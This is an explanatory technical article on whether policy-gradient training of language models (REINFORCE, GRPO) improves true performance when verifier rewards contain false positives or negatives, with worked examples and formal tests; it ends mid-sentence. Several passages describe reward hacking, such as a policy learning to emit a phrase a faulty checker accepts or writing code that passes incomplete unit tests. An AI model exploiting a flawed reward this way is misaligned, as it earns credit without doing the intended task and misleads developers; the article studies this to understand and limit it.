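# Whether policy-gradient updates improve true performance when the reward is noisy or corrupted

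## What a policy gradient is and when it tracks true improvement

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by estimating the slope of the average score with respect to the model's parameters and moving the parameters up that slope. Developers use these methods to train language models on scores from programs that check mathematical answers, unit tests run on generated code, and other models that imitate human judgments.

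All of these scoring procedures make mistakes, and the training algorithm uses only the score. An update that raises a faulty score may or may not make the model better at the intended task, depending on the kind of mistake, how the algorithm samples and rescales its data, and how long training goes on.

### From rewards to a gradient

A *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. For a prompt $x$, say a mathematics problem, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for all of its parameters. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the score of that answer, often simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training aims to raise the *expected reward*, the average over prompts and over the answers the policy would give to them. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) states this objective for language models:

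$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

A checker that marks 42 right and 41 wrong gives no hint of how to change a billion parameters. The policy gradient gets around this by differentiating the probabilities and leaving the reward alone. For a single prompt, and using the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla V = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,]$$

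The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$, called the *score function* of the answer, is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. Its length and direction differ between answers. The last expression is an average over the policy's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling some answers, scoring them and averaging the results. A language model writes its answer in pieces of text called tokens, and the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model already computes.

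In practice the algorithm multiplies the score function by the *advantage* $A(y)$, the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt:

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\,[\,A(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,]$$

This is the policy-gradient formula in its usual form. Answers that beat the average become more likely and answers that fall short become less likely. Subtracting the average, or any other *baseline* $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer, leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one:

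$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y)$$
$$= b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline does change how much individual estimates vary around that expectation. Suppose the policy already answers a prompt correctly every time, in many different wordings. There is nothing left to learn, so the true gradient is zero. Without a baseline, each update still raises the probability of the sampled wording with weight 1, and these updates cancel only over a great many samples. With the average reward as the baseline, every weight is zero. High variance remains the best-known weakness of the plain method. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, using the prompt's expected reward as the baseline minimizes this variance.

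*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named the method REINFORCE and proved that its average update never has a negative inner product with the gradient of expected reward. The proof assumes that the baseline does not depend on the chosen output and that the rule generating the rewards stays the same over time. The result applies to the reward the algorithm receives, even if that reward does not measure true performance.

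### One training step with GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. The algorithm most closely associated with RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

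*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, gives the settings of a real run. At each step the algorithm takes 32 questions and has 16 answers to each, 512 in all. The verifier checks every answer against a rule. For mathematics it compares the final answer, which the model must put in a fixed place such as a box, with the reference solution; for programming contests it runs the code on test cases. (A second rule-based reward, for laying the answer out in the required format, enters the sum with equal weight.) GRPO then standardizes the rewards within each group. With $\bar r$ for the group's average reward and $s$ for the standard deviation of its rewards, the advantage of answer $i$ is

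$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, the verifier marks all 16 correctly, and there is no other reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm multiplies each answer's score function by its advantage, averages over the batch, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. To keep the policy from changing abruptly, the algorithm also caps the gain from any single change in probability and adds a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy. Over 10,400 such steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

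GRPO's advantage departs from the formula in two ways. First, the group mean includes the answer's own reward, which breaks Williams's condition on the baseline. This has little effect, since the algebra in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) implies that it only shrinks the estimate by a constant factor, 15/16 for a group of 16. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which matters more because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt and depends on the sampled rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that this division makes the estimate biased, when it would otherwise be proportional to an unbiased one. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

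### True reward and observed reward

The formulas above contain a single reward, but a training run involves two. The *true reward* $r$ is what the designer intends, and the *observed reward* $\tilde r$ is what the algorithm receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized this distinction in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and asked how a learner can do well on the true reward when it sees only the observed one. They pointed out that this is harder than dealing with ordinary noise, because a corrupted reward can be wrong even on average. They also proved that no learner can be relied on to do well without some assumption about the corruption.

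A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Incomplete unit tests are a common source. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and all its tests use positive numbers. A program that starts from zero and keeps the largest value it encounters passes them all, but returns zero for a list of negative numbers. Real test suites can be this incomplete. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares MBPP, a standard collection of short Python tasks with about three tests per task, with an extended version that has about 105. A wrong program that passes the smaller suite passes every time the policy writes it, so the error does not average out over repeated attempts.

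A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", though the two are equal. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these wrongful rejections were caused by ordinary words in the answer, formatting, or differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

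A false negative or a false positive changes the advantage of every answer in the group. In the earlier example, 4 of the 16 answers are right. If the verifier rejects one of them, its advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.48, so the update makes that answer less likely, while the advantage of the other three rises to +2.08. If the verifier instead accepts a wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.48, the same as each right answer now gets. False negatives can also leave a group contributing nothing to the update, when the verifier rejects every right answer. Early in one of the training runs that Xu and colleagues analyzed, the verifier accepted no answers for 50% of the prompts, but according to language-model annotations, only 35% of the prompts had no right answer.

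What counts as an error in the reward depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the true reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, then a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, even when the verifier compares final answers perfectly. Most of the experimental work takes the correctness of the final answer or program as the true reward, so any claim that training improved true performance depends on whether that choice is right.

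Replacing $r$ with $\tilde r$ in the policy-gradient formula gives the gradient of the expected observed reward, $\tilde V$. Williams's theorem still applies, but to $\tilde V$. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes the working premise of RLVR as the assumption that raising $\tilde V$ will also raise $V$ if $\tilde r$ is a good enough stand-in for $r$.

### Three senses of tracking true improvement

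The premise can hold in three senses, and each requires different evidence. We write $\Delta\theta$ for the change in the parameters from one step.

- The expected update points uphill on the true reward: $\nabla V(\theta) \cdot \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] > 0$. Equivalently, the *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the expected update and the gradient of the expected true reward, is positive.
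- A real step raises the true reward: $V(\theta + \Delta\theta) > V(\theta)$, where $\Delta\theta$ comes from a finite sample of answers and has a finite length.
- The whole run ends with a better policy: $V(\theta_T) > V(\theta_0)$ after $T$ steps.

For very short steps, the change in true reward is close to $\nabla V \cdot \Delta\theta$, so if the expected update has a positive inner product with $\nabla V$, steps help on average, but an individual step can still do harm. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the policy gives the right one a sixteenth of the time, and a verifier gets each verdict wrong independently with probability one in ten. The expected update then improves the true reward. Among groups of 16 samples with exactly one right answer, the verifier accepts that answer in about 90% of cases, and the step helps. In about 2% it rejects all 16, and the policy doesn't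 change. In the remaining 8% it rejects the right answer and accepts at least one copy of the wrong one, so the step lowers the true reward. Even a step in a direction that increases the true reward at first can do harm if it is too long, because the gradient at the starting point no longer gives a good approximation of the change.

Good early steps do not guarantee a good run either. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers but also accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, which the policy almost never uses. At first nearly every accepted answer is right, so true and observed reward rise together. But the phrase is rewarded whenever it appears, so it becomes more common and can eventually replace solving the problem. Something close to this happened with a checker for logic puzzles in one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, where true and observed reward diverged only from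 about step 250. But in Zhang's experiment, a small model trained for 400 steps on the thin MBPP tests still improved on held-out tasks despite collecting 8.37 points of inflated reward, and it finished only 0.20 points behind a copy trained on the extended tests.

Training can also succeed after the true reward first falls. Suppose a prompt has three answers with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the policy gives them with probabilities 0.39, 0.60 and 0.01, and the verifier wrongly scores the middling answer 0. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, the gradient for each parameter is the answer's probability times its advantage. Under the observed reward, the middling answer at first loses probability faster than the best answer gains it, and the expected true reward falls slightly. But only the best answer has a positive advantage, so its probability keeps growing until the policy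 gives it almost every time. An accurate reward would have sent most of the early gains to the middling answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such answers can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, so they count some reward errors as beneficial. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt. The benefit also depends on the starting policy, and the same wrong score matters far less if that policy rarely gives the middling answer.

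## How a softmax policy turns rewards into an update

The score function in the policy-gradient formula depends on how the parameters produce the probabilities. Language models use a *softmax*. The network computes a number, the *logit*, for every option, and the softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. With $z_i$ for the logit of answer $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability,

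$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The mathematics is simplest in the *tabular* case, where a prompt has a short list of possible answers and the policy has a separate logit for each, which it can adjust independently. A language model applies the softmax to one token at a time, not to whole answers. In a neural network, the answers also share parameters, which adds a second step to the calculation.

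### The score vector

The logarithm of the softmax is $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. A small increase in $z_j$ raises the first term only if $j$ is the chosen answer $i$, but it always raises the second term, at rate $p_j$. The score function is therefore

$$\nabla_z \log p_i = e_i - p$$

where $p$ is the vector of all the probabilities and $e_i$ is the unit vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

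Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third is correct. The average reward is 0.1.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Score vector | Length of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) | 1.12 |

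If the policy samples the third answer, the update raises that answer's logit and lowers the other two. The first falls twice as far as the second, only because it is twice as likely; the two are equally wrong. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, also derives the length of the score vector:

$$\|e_i - p\| = \sqrt{1 - 2p_i + \textstyle\sum_k p_k^2}$$

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer, which is 0.46 here. Rare answers have longer score vectors than common ones, so one sample of a rare answer moves the logits further for the same advantage.

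### The exact gradient

With this score vector, the policy-gradient formula becomes

$$\nabla_z V = \sum_i p_i A_i (e_i - p) = \sum_i p_i A_i e_i - p \sum_i p_i A_i$$

The last sum is the average advantage, which is zero by definition. This leaves

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_i} = p_i A_i$$

Each answer's entry in the gradient is its probability times its advantage. In the example the gradient is (−0.06, −0.03, 0.09).

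The gradient's entries always sum to zero, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the expected reward. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the gradient unchanged, as does subtracting a baseline. A judge that grades every answer half a point too generously therefore doesn't affect the exact gradient, but a judge that is too generous to only some answers does.

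The factor $p_i$ also means that the logits of unlikely answers barely change. If the policy gives a correct answer one time in a million, the gradient for that answer's logit is at most a millionth, even when computed exactly rather than estimated from samples. Shang and colleagues use this to prove that if two reward functions disagree only on answers that are rare enough at the start, the two resulting policies stay close for a given training time. With separate logits, a reward error of size 1 and one unit of training time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), their bound guarantees that the policies stay within 0.01 of each other only if the disputed answers start with a total probability below about one in a million. This limit shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem offers little protection against a rare answer that a faulty verifier keeps rewarding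 through a long run.

### One matrix, three roles

The gradient says how the logits should move. To find out what happens to the probabilities we need the derivative of the softmax itself, which is the matrix

$$F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the three answers it is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & -0.18 & -0.06 \\ -0.18 & 0.21 & -0.03 \\ -0.06 & -0.03 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

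First, $F$ is the *Jacobian* of the softmax, meaning that its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which $p_i$ changes as $z_j$ rises. The expected reward is the sum of $p_i r_i$, so its gradient is $F r$, where $r$ is the vector of rewards. In the example, only the third reward is 1, so $F r$ is the third column of $F$, which matches the gradient found above. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases much of its analysis on this matrix.

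The matrix $F$ is also the covariance of the score vector $e_i - p$, because the score averages to zero over the policy's own answers and $(e_i - p)(e_i - p)^\top$ averages to $F$. The average score of $G$ independent samples therefore has covariance $F/G$, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses to describe the randomness of training on a finite group.

$F$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a change in the logits alters the distribution. For a small change $\delta$, the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the old policy and the new one is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$. When the policy puts almost all its probability on one answer, every entry of $F$ is close to zero, so even a sizable change in the logits hardly alters the policy.

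### The natural gradient and the replicator equation

The ordinary gradient is the direction that gains the most reward for a given distance in logits. This measure of distance is somewhat arbitrary, because the same distance can change behavior a lot or hardly at all. The *natural gradient* is the direction that gains the most reward for a given change in the distribution, as measured by the Fisher information matrix $F$. It equals the inverse of $F$ times the ordinary gradient. (Strictly, $F$ has no inverse, because it sends a constant shift of all the logits to zero, but such a shift doesn't affect the policy.) Since the ordinary gradient equals $F A$, where $A$ is the vector of advantages, the natural gradient is $A$, without the ordinary gradient's factor of probability.

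If the logits move at the rate $A$, the probabilities move at the rate $F A$, which gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - V)$$

This is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, where $p_i$ is the share of a population that follows strategy $i$. Strategies with above-average payoffs spread and the others decline. The ordinary gradient applies $F$ twice and produces a less tidy equation, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set beside the replicator:

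$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i \Big( p_i A_i - \sum_k p_k^2 A_k \Big)$$

The two methods treat the example quite differently.

| Method | Rate of change of the logits | Rate of change of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | (−0.06, −0.03, 0.09) | (−0.0144, +0.0018, +0.0126) |
| Natural gradient | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.9) | (−0.06, −0.03, 0.09) |

Under the ordinary gradient, the second answer at first becomes more likely, even though it is wrong. Its logit falls, but the first answer's logit falls further, and the second answer gains some of the probability that the first loses. The expected reward still rises, at a rate of 0.0126. Under the natural gradient, both wrong answers become less likely from the start.

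The extra factor of probability also favors correct answers that are already common. Suppose two answers are equally correct and the policy gives one twice as often as the other. Under the ordinary gradient, the more common answer's logit rises twice as fast, so the ratio of their probabilities grows, whereas under the replicator equation it stays the same. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that under the ordinary gradient this ratio keeps growing throughout training for options that share the highest reward.

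Rad and colleagues reach the replicator equation another way, starting from a step that maximizes expected advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The step multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A_i}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For small steps, this is the replicator equation. They call the result GRPO with KL regularization, but GRPO's usual penalty measures distance from a reference copy of the policy that stays fixed for many steps. Adding that penalty does not turn GRPO's update into a natural gradient.

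Inverting the Fisher matrix exactly takes too much computation for a large network. Hennes and colleagues avoid the inversion by skipping the derivative of the softmax and using the ordinary gradient for the rest of the network. Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* that the natural gradient converges faster than the ordinary gradient when the gradients are exact, but may never reach the best policy when they are estimated from samples.

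### Small gradients at the corners

The possible probability vectors for three answers form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. Suppose the policy is close to the corner for the first answer, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and again only the third answer is correct. The exact gradient is about (−0.0098, −0.0001, 0.0099), with a length of 0.014. This is about one eighth of the length in the earlier example, 0.11, even though the policy is now worse.

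The length of the correct answer's score, meanwhile, has grown from 1.12 to 1.39. By Li's formula, it can approach $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, when a rare answer competes with a nearly certain one. The dominant answer's score has a length of only 0.02. The exact gradient is small even though the correct answer's score is large, because the gradient weights each score by how often the answer occurs. In these examples, the gradient equals the correct answer's score multiplied by that answer's probability, so a score of length 1.39 that occurs once in a hundred samples averages out to 0.014. With sampled gradients, the wrong answers add noise. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) shows that their contributions are nearly perpendicular to the true gradient when the correct answer is rare.

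The gradient also shrinks near the good corner. Lu and colleagues note that the best policy gives one answer with certainty, which a softmax can only approach as the logits go to infinity, and that the landscape flattens along the way. A small gradient is therefore no evidence that training has nearly finished. Mei and colleagues prove that, with a single best answer, the gradient's length is at least that answer's probability times the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward. They also show by example that the bound fails without the probability factor. With rewards of 5, 4 and 4, a policy that gives the best answer 0.2% of the time and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two falls short by nearly a full point, yet its gradient has a length of less than 0.003.

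Hennes and colleagues show the practical harm in a simple game, *matching pennies*. The learner wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees the exact payoff of every action, so there is no sampling noise. When they add a third action that always forfeits the round, the ordinary softmax gradient adapts so slowly after the switch that its shortfall against always playing tails grows in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stays constant for Hedge, an older algorithm that is essentially the replicator equation in discrete steps. The opponent's switch stands in for any situation where a policy has become confident in the wrong answer, such as after a period of faulty rewards.

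### Answers that share features

So far each answer has had its own logit. In a *linear softmax policy*, each answer $y$ has a fixed vector of features $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of those features with the parameters, $z_y = \phi(y) \cdot \theta$. A gradient step on $\theta$ now moves all the answers whose features overlap. Shang and colleagues write the rate of change of an answer's logit as

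$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = p_y A_y \,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{w \neq y} p_w A_w \,\phi(w) \cdot \phi(y)$$

The first term is the contribution of $y$ itself, as in the tabular case. The second sums the contributions of all the other answers $w$, each weighted by its similarity to $y$. If the feature vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the second term is zero and the expression reduces to the tabular result.

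Suppose that in the original example the feature vectors have length 1, the second and third answers have an inner product of 0.8, and the first is perpendicular to both. The second and third might be solutions that use the same method, with an arithmetic slip in the second. The logits then change at rates of −0.06, +0.042 and +0.066. The wrong second answer's logit now rises because rewarding the third answer also raises the logits of answers with similar features. The second answer's probability grows by 0.0176 per unit of time, more than twice the correct answer's 0.0083.

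The expected reward still rises, but at a rate of 0.0083, compared with 0.0126 with separate logits. If the reward is accurate and the gradient is exact, the expected reward cannot initially fall, whatever the features, because its rate of improvement is the squared length of the gradient in $\theta$. An error in the reward removes that guarantee, and how far the harm spreads to other answers then depends partly on how similar the answers are.

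### Shared parameters in neural networks

A neural network has no fixed feature vector for each answer, but the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters serves a similar purpose. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) collects the inner products of these gradients, for all pairs of prompts and answers, in a matrix. If every off-diagonal entry were zero, training on one example would not affect the others. This is rarely true of language models, because they use the same parameters for all examples.

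The mechanism is easiest to see in a language model's last layer, which multiplies a feature vector summarizing the text so far by a matrix to produce a logit for every token. When training rewards a token in one context, the change to this matrix also raises the token's logit in any other context whose features point in a similar direction. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found that the mean cosine similarity between features from different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two fairly small open models. If the feature vectors had equal length, around 60% of the increase in a token's logit from a last-layer update would carry over to a typical unrelated context. Tomihari argues that this helps explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and less varied. The figures cover only the last layer, and changes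 in earlier layers can distinguish contexts more finely.

Sharing parameters across states can also suppress a good action before the agent has had a chance to try it. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe an agent that must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so every update there correctly lowers its logit. If the staircase has features similar to the corridor's, the logit falls there too. For linear features, they prove that the probability of descending at the staircase shrinks exponentially with the accumulated suppression. They also measured feature correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 in deep networks trained on dungeon and survival games.

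Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar effect across prompts in a language model. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two characters on multiple-choice science questions. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt began with label A and refused when it began with label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model took on each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on label A prompts only, accurately rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On label B prompts, which contained the same questions, it fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model had learned to answer as Alice everywhere. The researchers built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training does such damage. It does show that training with an accurate reward can improve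 performance on the training prompts while damaging it on others.

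## Testing whether one update raises the true reward

When the reward contains errors, training follows one gradient while the designer cares about another. Write $g = \nabla V$ for the gradient of the expected true reward and $\tilde g = \nabla \tilde V$ for the gradient of the expected observed reward. Gradient ascent on the observed reward moves the parameters by $\eta \tilde g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is small, the true reward changes by

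$$V(\theta + \eta \tilde g) - V(\theta) \approx \eta \; g \cdot \tilde g$$

A short enough step therefore raises the true reward if the inner product $g \cdot \tilde g$ is positive and lowers it if the inner product is negative. The alignment has the same sign as the inner product.

### How long a step is safe

How long a step can be before it does harm depends on how sharply the expected reward curves. If its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance in the parameters, then

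$$V(\theta + \eta \tilde g) \;\ge\; V(\theta) + \eta \; g \cdot \tilde g - \frac{\beta}{2}\, \eta^2 \,\|\tilde g\|^2$$

The right-hand side exceeds $V(\theta)$ whenever the inner product is positive and

$$\eta < \frac{2 \; g \cdot \tilde g}{\beta \, \|\tilde g\|^2}$$

so a poorly aligned update is safe only for shorter steps. For a policy with a separate logit for each answer and rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that $\beta$ is at most 5/2.

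Take the three answers from before, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, of which only the third is correct. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts the second answer as well. The true gradient is (−0.06, −0.03, 0.09) and the observed one is (−0.24, 0.18, 0.06). Their inner product is 0.0144 and their cosine is 0.42, so the update passes the test. The bound guarantees an improvement for any learning rate below 0.12. This is very cautious, since computing the new probabilities directly shows that accuracy ends above its starting value of 10% for any learning rate up to about 8.7. A long enough step does lower accuracy, because the second answer's logit rises three times as fast as the third's and the second answer eventually takes probability from the third.

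Part of the caution comes from using one value of $\beta$ everywhere. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a local bound on the curvature. For separate logits, this bound is three times the length of the true gradient at each point. In the example, it is 0.34 instead of 2.5, which allows steps about seven times as long, provided the gradient stays about as short along the way.

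For neural networks, Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, bound the change in the log-odds of a correct answer, $\log \frac{V}{1-V}$, on a single prompt. Let $w$ be an update direction of length 1 and $s$ the length of the step. Let $g^+$ be the average score function of the right answers and $g^-$ that of the wrong ones. The difference $g^+ - g^-$ points the same way as the true gradient, and for short enough steps

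$$\Big|\, \Delta \log \frac{V}{1-V} - s \; w \cdot (g^+ - g^-) \,\Big| \;\le\; (L + 8G^2)\, s^2$$

where $G$ is the greatest possible length of a score function and $L$ is the fastest rate at which it can change with the parameters. The direction $w$ can be anything, including one computed from a faulty reward. Nobody knows $L$ and $G$ for a large language model, so the bound doesn't supply a usable learning rate, but it does imply that the safe step shrinks in proportion to $w \cdot (g^+ - g^-)$.

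Suk and Duan also construct a problem in which every update has positive alignment, but accuracy falls at every step and tends to zero if the constant step size is too large. Accuracy falls because of the second-order term, which is negative when the wrong answers' scores vary more along the update direction than the right answers' scores do. Some wrong answers then gain far more than the average wrong answer, as the second answer did above. Suk and Duan consider this plausible for language models, which can be wrong in many more ways than they can be right.

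### Two tests for a policy with separate logits

With separate logits, each entry of the gradient is the answer's probability times its advantage. Write $\tilde A_i = \tilde r_i - \tilde V$ for the advantage under the observed reward. The inner product is then

$$g \cdot \tilde g = \sum_i p_i^2 \, A_i \, \tilde A_i$$

An answer contributes positively if its two rewards are both above or both below their averages, and negatively if one is above and the other is below. Squaring the probabilities gives common answers most of the influence.

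The natural gradient leads to a different sum, because it is simply the vector of advantages. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) derives the same form for tasks with several successive choices, where the expected total reward after each choice replaces the reward. Natural-gradient ascent on the observed reward thus moves the logits at the rate $\tilde A$, and the true reward changes at the rate

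$$g \cdot \tilde A = \sum_i p_i \, A_i \, \tilde A_i = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, \tilde r)$$

This is the covariance of the two rewards over the policy's own answers. It differs from the ordinary test only in that the probabilities are not squared, but this is enough to reverse the result.

Suppose the verifier now wrongly accepts the first answer instead of the second. The average true reward is still 0.1, and the average observed reward is 0.7.

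| Answer | Probability | True advantage | Observed advantage | Term in the ordinary test | Term in the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.0108 | −0.018 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.0063 | +0.021 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.0027 | +0.027 |
| Total | | | | −0.0018 | +0.030 |

The covariance is positive, so natural-gradient ascent initially raises accuracy at a rate of 0.030. The ordinary inner product is negative, with a cosine of about −0.06, so plain gradient ascent lowers accuracy at a rate of 0.0018.

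Plain gradient ascent moves the three logits at rates of 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03. The correct answer's logit rises, but the first answer's rises six times as fast, and the correct answer loses more probability to the first than it gains from the second. No choice of learning rate avoids this. After one step, the probability of the correct answer is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.6\,e^{0.15\eta} + 0.3\,e^{-0.24\eta}}$$

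which is below 0.1 for every positive $\eta$. The natural gradient instead raises the logits of both accepted answers at the same rate, 0.3, so they share what the second answer loses in proportion to their current probabilities. Even so, the first answer stays six times as likely as the third, which means that accuracy can never exceed one in seven. Passing the covariance test guarantees an improvement, but it may be a small one.

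When both rewards are either 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, \tilde r) = V(1-V)\, J$$

Here $J$ is *Youden's index*, which equals one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Both rates weight each answer by its probability under the policy. In the example, the verifier accepts every correct answer and two thirds of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 1/3. Natural-gradient ascent on one prompt raises the true reward if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones ($J > 0$). The example shows that this condition is not enough for plain gradient ascent.

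The ordinary test also depends on how the policy divides probability among its wrong answers. If the first answer is replaced by six different wrong answers, each with probability 0.1 and each accepted, the accuracy, error rates and covariance stay the same. But the inner product becomes +0.0072, because the squares of six small probabilities add up to much less than the square of one large one. Under plain gradient ascent, accepted mistakes therefore do the most damage when they are all the same wrong answer.

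The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, which the verifier accepts. It gives thirty other correct answers 1% of the time each, all rejected, and forty wrong answers 1% of the time each, all accepted. The verifier is worse than chance, with $J = -0.5$, and the covariance is −0.12. The ordinary inner product is still positive, at +0.0092, because the common answer's positive term is larger than the rare answers' negative terms combined.

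### Imitating the accepted answers

Some developers replace the policy gradient with a simpler procedure: sample answers, keep those that the verifier accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculates how much this raises the true reward if the criterion for acceptance is faulty. For a single prompt, the result reduces to

$$V_{\text{new}} - V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, \tilde r)}{\tilde V}$$

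This formula is exact for a policy change of any size, as long as the model learns to imitate the accepted answers perfectly. In the example, the model stops giving the second answer and gives the other two in the same ratio as before, which raises accuracy from 10% to 14.3%.

However, Russo also proves that the first gradient step of imitation points in the same direction as the plain policy gradient. With separate logits, imitation in the example therefore lowers accuracy at first, and raises it only if training continues on the same fixed set of accepted answers. Policy-gradient training draws new answers after every step, and in this example its accuracy keeps falling.

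Russo splits the gain in true reward into two factors, the correlation between the true and observed advantages and how strongly the observed reward separates good choices from bad ones. An observed reward with a lower correlation can do better if it separates the choices more strongly. In a constructed example, 99 of 100 options have an average reward of 0.5 but mostly give rewards close to 0 or 1, while the other reliably gives about 0.9. Counting only rewards above a fairly high threshold as successes favors the reliable option and works better than using the rewards directly. If the threshold is too high, the update favors the erratic options that sometimes give almost 1, and the true reward falls.

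### Errors that depend only on correctness

The counterexample needs a verifier that treats one wrong answer differently from another. Suppose instead that it accepts every wrong answer with the same probability $\rho^+$ and rejects every right answer with the same probability $\rho^-$, on all prompts, and that nothing else about the answer matters. For a true reward of 0 or 1, the average observed reward of an answer is

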